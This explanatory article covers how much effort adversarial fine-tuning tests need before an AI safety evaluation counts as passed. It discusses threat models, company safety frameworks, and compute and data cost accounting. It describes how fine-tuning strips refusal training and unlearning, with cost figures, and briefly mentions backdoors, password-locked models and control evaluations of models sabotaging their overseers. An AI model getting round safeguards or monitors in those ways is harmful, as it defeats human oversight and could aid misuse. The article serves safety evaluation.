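# How Much Effort an Adversarial Fine-Tune Must Spend Before an AI Safety Evaluation Counts as Passed

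## What a fine-tuning stress test is and what passing it claims

A fine-tuning stress test is a safety evaluation in which testers retrain an AI model to make it more dangerous, then measure how dangerous it has become. This retraining is called adversarial fine-tuning. It simulates an attacker who can change the model and wants to remove its safeguards or bring out abilities it does not normally show. The attack budget is everything the simulated attacker may use, including compute, data, attempts, time and expertise. A successful attack shows that the model has a weakness, but the developer learns much less from a failed one, and how much less depends on the budget.

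### Weights and how training changes them

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Those strengths are numbers called weights, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into something people can use, and needs far less computing power.

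Most of post-training is fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower task, and anyone who can change the weights can do more of it. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies examples of the output they want, such as questions paired with answers, and the weights shift until the model's output resembles them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a person or program scores it, and the weights shift to make high-scoring outputs more likely, so the trainer doesn't need to supply example answers. Developers use both methods to make models helpful and safe, and attackers can use them to undo that work.

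Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a batch as the set of examples used in one training iteration. Each iteration updates the weights once, and that update is called a step. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. With 6,400 examples and batches of 64, an epoch takes 100 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps goes over the data ten times. People also measure training data in tokens, the short chunks of text (a word or part of one) that a language model works with. The learning rate is a multiplier that sets how far each step moves the weights. A rate that is too low hardly changes the model, and one that is too high can wreck it.

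Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of compute when a model has tens of billions of them. The usual alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small addition to it (MBZUAI, *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning*, 2026). The addition to each table of weights is the product of two thin tables, whose shorter side is called the rank. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

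Using LoRA to save money often doesn't weaken the attack. *LoRA Without Regret*, a comparison of the two methods by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning even at small ranks. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave very different structures in the weights. LoRA also typically needs a learning rate about ten times larger, and according to Thinking Machines Lab's *lora primer*, people who switch to it often keep the old setting by mistake. In a stress test, that mistake could produce a weak attack and make the model look robust.

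### Three kinds of safeguard

In refusal training, the industry's standard defence, the developer fine-tunes a model to decline harmful requests, using examples of refusals or reinforcement learning from human ratings. This changes which requests the model will answer but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that a few steps of fine-tuning can undo refusal training.

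Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge that a model has already acquired. Several methods push the model's internal activity on a "forget set" of dangerous text towards random noise, while using a "retain set" of harmless text to preserve its other abilities. Researchers commonly test the result with the WMDP benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber topics that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Qi and colleagues found that models that score no better than guessing after unlearning often still hold the information in a form that is easy to recover.

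The third approach is to filter dangerous text out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training. This makes sense because an attacker only has to restore a refusal-trained model's willingness to answer, but has to teach a filtered model the subject.

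*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained on filtered data can still answer dangerous questions when someone puts the relevant textbook or paper in the prompt. It also reports that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but much less well for narrow topics or for traits such as toxicity.

### Why testers retrain the model

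In most safety evaluations, testers write prompts and look for harmful answers without changing the model's weights. The worst answer they find sets only a lower limit on how badly the model can behave, because they can try only a tiny share of possible prompts. If other people can retrain the model, testing with prompts alone also misses attacks that use retraining.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared prompt attacks with tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activity. They applied eight unlearning methods to a Meta model with 8 billion weights, then tried to recover the biology knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The original model answered 70% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and the unlearning method with the best overall score reduced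 that to 26%. The best prompt attack raised it to only 28%, so an evaluator who tried only prompts would have called the model safe, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

One method in the same experiment, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), held the score to 36% under every attack. TAR passed in a sense, but few people would want to use the model it produced, because its writing was often not fluent even before any attack.

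Outsiders can gain the ability to retrain a model in several ways. The developer may publish the weights for download, as with Meta's Llama or DeepSeek's R1. Or it may keep the weights and sell a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train the model on data they upload. Che and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning on ten examples broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Someone could also steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

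Openly released weights are the hardest case, because nobody can recall a downloaded file, and one professional team can strip the safeguards and release the altered model for ordinary users to download. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, not by its behaviour on release. The UK AI Security Institute likewise calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step" for open-weight releases. Few developers have reported such testing, and Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight release with published pre-release tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

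There is also a case for stress-testing closed models with fine-tuning. Che and colleagues compare this to designing buildings for loads several times greater than they should ever carry. In their experiments, fine-tuning attacks generally recovered more capability than the best prompt attacks, so withstanding fine-tuning is some evidence that a model would also withstand prompts nobody has thought of yet.

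### Three practices with the same problem

Capability elicitation means using prompting, tools or training to get a model to perform as well as it can. A low score is hard to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it. To test elicitation methods, researchers build password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Since the researchers know the model has the ability, they can tell when a method fails to elicit it.

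In backdoor research, someone trains a model to behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and researchers then train it further to see whether the planted behaviour survives. The extra training is usually the defence here. Its budget matters just as much, since a backdoor that survives a short, careless clean-up may not survive a thorough one.

A control evaluation instead assumes that the model itself is trying to get round the people running it. One team sets up monitoring and restrictions. Another looks for ways past them by prompting or training a model to act as a saboteur. If the monitors catch every attempt, that could be because the monitoring is good or because the sabotage was poor.

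### What success proves and what failure proves

Zhang (2026) writes in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that "defensive claims are implicitly universal, whereas attack claims need only be existential." One successful attack shows that a safeguard can be broken, but showing that it can't be broken would require ruling out every attack available to the adversary, including attacks nobody has invented. A failed attack proves only that a particular attacker failed with a particular budget.

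Very little extra effort can turn a failed attack into a successful one. Qi and colleagues re-examined Representation Noising, a defence whose creators had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They ran the attack five times with the creators' own model, code and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples. At two of the learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the model almost as harmful as the version with no defence. The original figures fell within the range of the reruns, so they weren't wrong, but they described only one run, and an attacker can repeat the attack.

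TAR failed in the same way, despite claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps and testing against 28 attack variants. In *TamperBench* (2026), which covers 21 open-weight models and nine tampering attacks, current defences added after pre-training also largely failed.

Casper and colleagues write that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. The first figure counts examples and the second counts steps, so the contrast is a little less stark than it looks. For example, 300 steps with batches of 64 use 19,200 examples. A reader needs the batch size to tell how far apart the results are.

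Successful attacks need some scrutiny as well. Zhang complains that researchers often demonstrate attacks under favourable conditions, such as on a single version of a single model. This limits how far a success generalises, but the model that the attack broke still fails the test.

### The four parts of a pass

Because a failed attack says so little by itself, a pass needs a sentence with four parts in it: **attackers of kind A, spending at most B, did not raise measure M above threshold T.**

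A is whoever the testers were imitating, which might be a hobbyist with published tools or an organisation with the resources of an AI developer. B is the attack budget. M is whatever the testers measured, for instance accuracy on WMDP or the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, and T is the level at which they would have called the model unsafe. Replacing "did not" with "cannot" would change the claim from a report of what happened to a prediction about every other attack that fits the description.

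A little notation shows the size of that step. Let $S$ be the set of all attacks that an attacker of kind A could carry out for B or less, and let $M(a)$ be the score after attack $a$. The testers try some of these attacks, $a_1$ to $a_n$. Whatever they find,

$$\max_{i \le n} M(a_i) \;\le\; \max_{a \in S} M(a).$$

A pass means the left side stayed at or below T. The public cares about the right side, which may be much higher. More or better attempts can close the gap, and how fast they do so is partly a statistical question.

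Other industries have long made limited claims of this kind. Qi and colleagues cite the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools. A buyer can compare the 15 minutes with how long a guard takes to arrive, without assuming that the safe is unbreakable.

AI results seldom allow such a comparison. The data-filtering study from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners reported resistance to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that those steps cost only about $200.

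In this invented example, a company leaves B out of its claim. It tests a model called Heron on 100 questions about a dangerous laboratory technique and sets the threshold at 50 correct answers. Heron scores 31 before the attack and 38 after it. The company announces, "Adversarial fine-tuning did not raise Heron's score above 50."

Suppose one engineer spent an afternoon on the attack, using public data, 200 steps and a single learning rate. A month later, a graduate student trains Heron for 2,000 steps, tries three learning rates and gets a score of 63. The company's sentence now misleads everyone who relied on it. If the company had written "one engineer, using public data and 200 steps at one learning rate, did not raise Heron's score above 50", the sentence would still be true, and few readers would have found it very reassuring.

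Now suppose the same score of 38 was the best that five specialists could reach in three months and 400 runs. The announcement would be identical, but the student's 63 would now be a surprise, and the company would want to know how the specialists had missed a result that took so little effort.

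## Whose resources the test should match

Testers need to choose an attacker before they choose a budget, because the attacker's resources determine how large the budget has to be. A threat model describes who might misuse an AI model, what they want from it and what resources they have. To turn a threat model into a budget, testers name the attacker, list the attacker's money, skill, data, time and access, and give themselves at least as much.

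### Three invented attackers

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights and worries that someone will fine-tune the model to help make a biological weapon. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Novice | Skilled small group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for computing and data | $500 | $50,000 | $20 million |
| Skill | Can follow published instructions | Four people, two of whom have trained models for a living | 50 staff, including AI engineers and weapons scientists |
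| Data | Public datasets | Public datasets and several hundred examples of their own | Unpublished laboratory records |
| Working time | 8 days | 6 months | 2 years |
| Access | Downloaded weights, one rented chip | Downloaded weights, a rented server | Downloaded or stolen weights, its own data centre |

One engineer with $500 and published tools can match the novice in eight working days. That is a low standard, but the afternoon of work on Heron would not have met it.

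Matching the small group takes about 500 person-days of work, the equivalent of four people working full time for six months. Some of that time goes to writing training examples that require a biologist's knowledge. The group's members are unpaid, but testers draw salaries, and at $600 a day their work would cost $300,000. A company that matches only the $50,000 leaves out this labor, which makes up most of the attack.

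The state programme puts in about 25,000 person-days and has data that testers can't get, so no safety team will match all its resources. The developer can partly compensate by giving its testers things the state lacks, such as the original training data and help from the people who built the safeguard. It can also run attacks of several sizes and extrapolate, which works only if the results don't change suddenly between the largest test and the real attack. If neither approach is convincing, the developer should leave states out of the claim and say that the model withstood small groups.

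If the developer publishes the weights, the novice's column is misleading, because a novice can download a copy that a skilled group has already stripped of its safeguards. The test budget for an open release should therefore match the most capable actor who might share the result, even if the developer is mainly worried about novices. If the developer keeps the weights and sells a fine-tuning service instead, the novice and the group can train only in the ways the service allows, and the service may reject their data. The state's column hardly changes, because a state may steal the weights.

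### The EU's rule

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes the matching principle. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the people who led the drafting assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies. Appendix 3.2 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that at least "match[es] the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the risk scenario they are testing. The elicitation techniques it lists include fine-tuning.

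Both conditions apply, so the effort must meet the more demanding one. A company worried only about novices still has to use state-of-the-art methods, and a company worried about a government has to go beyond published methods if that government has better ones.

Appendix 3.3 covers tests of safeguards and explicitly mentions fine-tuning attacks. The more a company's case for release depends on a safeguard, the harder the company must test it. The company must also consider how likely the safeguard is to become less effective later.

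The Code is less specific about the resources this testing needs. Appendix 3.4 requires that testers have "adequate" compute, staff and engineering support. For time, it gives at least 20 business days as an example of what suits most risks and methods. It also suggests qualifications for testers, such as a PhD or three years of relevant work.

Twenty days has little to do with how long an attacker can keep trying, though it may be a reasonable minimum for preparing and running an evaluation. A company would need 25 testers to match the small group's 500 person-days in 20 days, and 1,250 to match the state programme's effort. Even then, 25 people working at once can't learn from each other's failures as well as four people can over six months.

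Committing to an elicitation standard is also easier than documenting the work. When the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies against Appendix 3.2, it marked five as "Not Mentioned".

### What companies promise

Most large developers have published a framework that explains how they will test for and manage severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists full elicitation, the intention not to underestimate what a model can do, as one element these frameworks share. That intention leaves open whose effort testers should match.

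Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) comes closest to an answer. It says the resources that testers put into elicitation should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threat models. This seems to let testers use fewer resources than the attacker and estimate what the attacker's greater resources could elicit, but Microsoft doesn't explain how.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They found that vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has met them. The scores cover only published documents, so they don't measure how hard any company's testers work, and a company with a vaguer document could be doing more.

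Microsoft reassesses its most advanced models at least every six months, partly to catch improvements in fine-tuning. It also screens a model that it has fine-tuned itself if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the base model's compute. Neither number is an attack budget. When the base model's compute is unknown, Microsoft uses a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as the threshold, and an attack costing a few hundred dollars would use a tiny fraction of that.

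OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and they should fine-tune it if OpenAI plans to release the weights. The high end is the right target because the most capable attacker does the damage, while a typical one may achieve nothing. The passage contains no numbers, although OpenAI assumed a seven-figure budget when it tested gpt-oss. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach, alongside a newer document on legal compliance.

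Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a less definite standard. Testers seek to apply "appropriate" software tools, computing power and other enhancements. Google admits that other actors may put "significantly more effort" into eliciting dangerous abilities than it puts into assessing them, though it doesn't expect this for AI research.

*Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was still Google's newest edition in late September, and that its threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons concerns "low to medium resourced actors". Both the invented small group and a group with a hundred times as much money might count as medium resourced.

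Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its actors in more detail. They range from people with an undergraduate science degree to groups backed by leading states. A "well-resourced team", such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, falls in between. But that money has to cover a whole weapons programme, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how much would go on fine-tuning. For its own testing, Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk.

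Anthropic has also tried comparing results instead of resources. It pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and hundreds of people have taken part. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* set the company's own testers the goal of finding at least as much as all these outsiders combined, and in October 2026 the company declared that an automated system had met it. The comparison covered attacks by prompt, so it isn't direct evidence about fine-tuning. Still, a developer could run the same kind of contest with fine-tuning to get some evidence about real attackers without guessing their budgets. But the people who enter such contests aren't state programmes, and when Anthropic set the goal, it wrote that it may in future need to stop actors more sophisticated than its existing tests could simulate.

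Readers of these frameworks can easily confuse the person a model might help with the person who attacks it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that companies' biological thresholds typically concern people with limited scientific expertise. These people need help with biology, but they may be excellent programmers or know someone who is. If testers base the attack budget on a "novice" because the biology threshold uses that word, they will simulate someone unskilled in both biology and programming.

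When Microsoft explains which models it must test, the US laws it gives as examples are state laws from California and New York. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Such a law gives a company a reason to stay vague, because an inspector could check a promise of 500 person-days, but nobody could easily prove that the company's effort was not "appropriate".

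### The argument for a ceiling

Matching the attacker's resources doesn't by itself limit the test budget, because testers can always imagine a richer attacker. The argument for a ceiling is that attackers could instead fine-tune a different model or train their own, and at some point either would take less effort than continuing to attack this one. Surviving an attack beyond that point adds little safety, because a sensible attacker would have switched to the alternative.

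Let $R$ be the attacker's resources and $A$ the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same dangerous help. The test then needs a budget of only

$$B = \min(R, A).$$

The small group has $50,000. If it could get the same help from another open model for $20,000, $20,000 is enough for the test.

Several companies accept a version of this reasoning when they decide whether to release a model. Microsoft considers how much a model adds beyond what existing tools, including open-weight models, already offer. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them. It can do so only if it discloses the change publicly, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic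 requires its board and a separate oversight trust to approve a decision that depends heavily on such a comparison.

The ceiling reduces the required testing least for the developer of the most capable open model. By definition, no other open model offers the same help, so the cheapest alternative may be to train one from scratch, at enormous cost. $A$ then exceeds $R$ for almost every attacker, so the tester must again match the attacker's resources.

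Companies also risk lowering one another's ceilings. Stelling and colleagues point out that when companies measure their risk against competitors, one company's lower standard lowers the baseline for the rest. A poorly protected release makes $A$ smaller, and the next developer can then justify testing with less effort. However, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

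As a partial solution, a developer should report how dangerous the model became, and say separately that an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. It can still use the ceiling to decide when to stop paying for attacks. When companies define how much help is too much, several compare the model with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best models of 2023. Rijo notes that Google's baseline has no generative AI. None of these baselines changes when a competitor releases a model recklessly.

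### Margins for later progress

The ceiling is less reassuring because attacks become cheaper after a model's release, as people find better methods and computing costs fall, and because nobody can recall published weights. OpenAI accordingly treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The developer of a closed model can test it again, as Microsoft does every six months, and add safeguards or withdraw the model if the result is bad. Testing a published model again can reveal a problem, but the developer can't fix it in the copies people already have.

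These facts don't defeat the argument outright, because the alternatives get cheaper too. The question is which cost falls faster. Suppose that attacks on the released model become cheaper by a factor of $r$ each year, and the alternatives by a factor of $s$. After $t$ years, an attack that cost $B$ at the time of the test costs $B/r^t$. For the pass still to mean something, that has to be at least as much as the attacker would be willing to pay, so the original budget must satisfy

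$$B \;\ge\; r^t \cdot \min\!\left(R, \frac{A}{s^t}\right).$$

In the small group's case, $R$ is $50,000 and $A$ is $20,000, and the developer might want the result to hold for three years. If the cost of an attack falls to a quarter each year and the cost of alternatives falls by half, an alternative will cost $2,500 after three years, and the test needs a budget of 64 times that, or $160,000. That is eight times the budget that would be enough on release day. If the cost of alternatives also falls to a quarter each year, $20,000 is still enough. If no alternative ever comes within the group's reach, the test needs 64 times $50,000, or $3.2 million.

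So the safety margin, the extra effort that allows for later progress, could be nothing or a factor of 64, depending on two rates that a developer can only guess. The formula also assumes that future progress works like extra money today. That is true of cheaper computing, which lets an attacker run more attempts. But testers may be unable to obtain a new kind of attack in advance, however much they spend.

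Developers can also build the margin into the score that triggers a warning. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its danger levels to warn that a model may reach those levels before the next full assessment, and it adjusts the thresholds if progress makes the buffer look too small. This requires no extra attacks, but it protects a developer only if the score rises gradually with more effort.

With a danger threshold of 50 and an alert at 40, Heron's score of 38 would have raised no alarm, and the graduate student would still have got 63. The student used at most 6,000 training steps, 30 times the company's 200. If the company had also trained for 6,000 steps, it would have caught the problem. That would have cost around $120, assuming Heron cost about as much per step as the model in the data-filtering study.

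Under Appendix 2.2 of the EU Code (Future of Life Institute's edition), signatories judging whether a new model is as safe as an older one must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, but each company decides how wide. For an open release, a developer would also have to choose how many years of improvement in attacks the margin should cover, and people may still be using the weights long after that. A developer that finds the resulting test too expensive can keep the weights closed and test again every few months, when it won't have to guess how far attacks have improved.

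## Counting compute and data

Developers need to measure the size of a test before they can judge whether it takes too many resources, or too few to mean much. Most papers on tamper resistance count training steps, and report that a safeguard "resisted 500 steps" or some larger number. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers could equally count tokens, compute or effort, and that mixing these measures makes results hard to compare. Steps are the easiest to report, but a single step can involve almost any amount of work.

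### From steps to dollars

The work in a step depends partly on the batch size and partly on the sequence length, which is the number of tokens in each example:

$$\text{tokens processed} = \text{steps} \times \text{batch size} \times \text{sequence length}.$$

The number of training steps doesn't determine how many tokens a model was trained on, because batch size and sequence length also vary. A run of 1,000 steps processes about 2 million tokens if each batch has 4 examples of 512 tokens, but about 262 million if each batch has 128 examples of 2,048 tokens.

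A rule of thumb converts tokens into compute:

$$C \approx 6PD.$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $P$ is the number of weights (also called parameters) and $D$ is the number of tokens processed. For each token, the model uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to change the weights takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to about six per weight per token. LoRA skips part of this second stage, so it needs closer to four.

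Real runs often use more. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used about 8.32 operations per weight per token in pre-training for their data-filtering study, *Deep Ignorance*, mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory.

The last conversion turns operations into GPU-hours and money. A GPU is the kind of chip that does the training, and a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour. The number of operations divided by the chip's actual speed gives the GPU-hours, and multiplying those by the hourly rental price gives the cost.

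In *Deep Ignorance*, the attackers trained for up to 10,000 steps, with batches of 16 and a sequence length of 2,048. That would come to 328 million tokens if every example were full length, and O'Brien and colleagues report 305 million. For a model with 6.86 billion weights,

$$C \approx 6 \times (6.86 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}.$$

The attack added only 0.06% to the 550 billion tokens the model had already processed in training. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours. The earlier estimate of about $200 therefore implies a rental price of just under $6 per GPU-hour. At $3 per GPU-hour, the attack would cost about $100.

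GPU-hours are also an imperfect measure, because they depend on how efficiently the software uses the chip. Each of the team's H100 chips processed about 35 million tokens an hour during pre-training, while each of the newer H200 chips processed only about 9 million during the attack. With better-tuned software, the same attack on the same data might have taken a quarter as many GPU-hours.

Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The cost fits these figures, but at the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* attack, 3,000 steps would take two chips about five hours. An attacker would have to rent many more chips to finish in minutes.

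Each step also takes more compute on a bigger model. Training a model with 700 billion weights on the same 305 million tokens would take about a hundred times the compute and cost around $20,000, yet a developer could describe both attacks as 10,000 steps. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so they take less compute to train.

### The Deep Ignorance attack

O'Brien and colleagues asked whether a model that had never read about dangerous biology would be harder to corrupt than one that had learned about it and then had safety training. They trained several models of the same design from scratch, varying how much biology text they removed. Each model trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science and instructions.

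To find that text, the team compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms. Their strong filter dropped any document that contained two or more of them, which removed about 8% of the documents in the first stage and 9% in the second. In the second stage, a weaker filter used a small AI classifier to check the flagged documents and kept the ones that looked harmless, so it removed only 5% of all documents. Even the most elaborate filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability.

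Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, while random guessing scores 25%. The team therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43%, while the models with strong and weak filtering scored 35% and 34%. The team also wrote a version that hid the answer choices from the model, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

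These scores leave a fairly small gap for an attack to close. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full benchmark, so even that model had learned only a modest amount about the subject. A stronger model might have more related knowledge for an attacker to build on.

For comparison, the team gave the unfiltered model one of two defences after training. The first, circuit breaking, retrains a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity. The second combines circuit breaking with training against simulated tampering with that activity. The team left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute and did poorly in other researchers' tests.

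The main attack used 24,453 scientific papers from WMDP's forget set. The attackers trained on the papers twice in each of four runs, two with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA. These runs produced the filtered models' tenfold advantage, mentioned earlier, over defences added after training. Across all the attacks, the filtered models were the most resistant in every comparison except one, where an attack on the model's internal activity worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not on the version that hid the alternatives.

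The team wrote new questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this until the attackers also fine-tuned the model. No defence or combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with access to the abstract.

The 10,000-step figure therefore describes an attacker who trains the model and then has it answer only from memory. How much this matters depends on the threat. An attacker who can find the right paper can also read it, so O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little in such cases. But a novice who doesn't understand the paper might still get a lot of help from a model that can explain it.

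The team doesn't present 10,000 steps as a high barrier either. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more, and a few thousand extra steps take very little compute.

### Ten earlier attack budgets

O'Brien and colleagues also collected attack sizes from ten earlier papers on attempts to recover dual-use biology knowledge from models with at least a billion weights. Three of the papers came from groups already mentioned here (Che and colleagues, Qi and colleagues, and the creators of TAR). The other seven came from Deeb and Roger and from teams led by Fan, Hu, Łucki, Muhamed, Qian and Sheshadri. In the table below, the first three columns of figures come from *Deep Ignorance*. The fourth is steps multiplied by batch size, and the fifth is the fourth divided by the number of unique examples.

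| Attackers | Steps | Batch size | Unique examples | Examples processed | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 8 | 4 | 15 | 32 | 2.1 |
| Fan and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 20 | 60 | 3 |
| Che and colleagues | 16 | 64 | 128 | 1,024 | 8 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 20 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 398 | 32 | 1,273 | 12,736 | 10 |
| TAR's creators | 500 | 128 | 54,258 | 64,000 | 1.2 |
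| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 50,000 | 64,000 | 1.3 |
| Qian and colleagues | 1,470 | 4 | 735 | 5,880 | 8 |
| Deeb and Roger | 1,570 | 4 | 628 | 6,280 | 10 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 2 |

The attacks rank differently by examples processed than by steps. The 3,000-step attack by Łucki and colleagues processed 3,000 examples, while the 500-step attack in the TAR paper processed 64,000. O'Brien and colleagues' attack ran for 20 times as many steps as the TAR paper's, but processed only 2.5 times as many examples and 1.5 times as many unique ones.

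Unique examples need a separate count because showing a model the same passage for the tenth time takes as much compute as showing it a new one but usually teaches it less. Deeb and Roger's 6,280 examples were 628 examples shown ten times each. An attacker can add more passes just by training for longer, but has to find or write any new examples.

The table omits sequence length, so readers can't convert its rows into tokens. O'Brien and colleagues recorded the largest value of each setting separately. If a paper's largest batch and longest run came from different experiments, multiplying them overstates the number of examples used in either one. The row for TAR may be too low. Its creators claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, which at any batch size above 32 would mean more examples than the *Deep Ignorance* attack used. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is missing because OpenAI didn't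 publish the figures.

The table lists the largest attack in each paper, not the smallest that worked. Qi and colleagues, for instance, trained for much longer than they needed to. If a safeguard broke, the reader needs to know how little training was enough to break it, and a 3,000-step run may have succeeded after 50 steps. The length of the longest run matters when the safeguard held. So the table does not rank the defences by strength.

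### The same model can take more or fewer steps

An attack's step count can change even when its data and settings stay the same. Two versions of a network can have different weights and give exactly the same answers, but one may learn faster than the other. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* to challenge *Deep Ignorance* on that paper's models.

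Researchers rewrote the weights of the strongly filtered model without changing its answers, which needed no extra training or data. After 293 steps of fine-tuning, the rewritten model reached 69% accuracy on the questions in its training data, the same as the unfiltered model, while the original filtered model reached 59%. The researchers could also make the unfiltered model look robust. The original unfiltered model typically took 125 steps to reach 60% on the training questions, and the filtered model took 150. After the researchers rewrote the unfiltered model to learn more slowly, it took 225 steps, although they had removed none of its knowledge.

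Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once testers allow for this effect, but their experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. With batches of 4, each run used 1,172 examples, less than 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and the examples were the benchmark's own questions instead of scientific papers. On 100 held-out questions, the faster version of the filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered model 60%. That gap may be real, but three runs per model and so few questions leave a lot of noise. They also used only one learning rate and a simple training method, and the rewriting may affect other methods differently.

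The narrower point is hard to dispute, since it has also been proved mathematically. Even completely removing information from a model can't guarantee that relearning it will be slow. If an attacker can, with little effort, rewrite a model into a form that learns faster, the developer should report the number of steps that form needs to relearn the information. Otherwise a developer could, perhaps by accident, raise the count without making the model any safer.

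### What the data costs

Compute probably cost much less than data in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 to create the WMDP datasets and tests, about a thousand times the estimated cost of the GPUs. They suggest that good training data may become the main obstacle for attackers, who might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help. The papers in WMDP are fairly harmless stand-ins for truly dangerous material, which could be harder to collect.

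But an attacker might pay far less. The $200,000 also paid for the test questions, and the papers came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. O'Brien and colleagues didn't have to build the collection, because its makers share it with researchers who register. Reusing existing work like this costs almost nothing. As a precaution, however, the team withheld the documents that its own filters had removed.

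The amount of data an attacker needs depends heavily on the safeguard. Ten examples were enough to break GPT-3.5's safeguards, but two passes over 80,000 examples didn't teach the filtered models the knowledge left out of their training data. A developer can therefore argue that the scarcity of dangerous data protects a model that lacks the knowledge, but not one that has only been trained to refuse.

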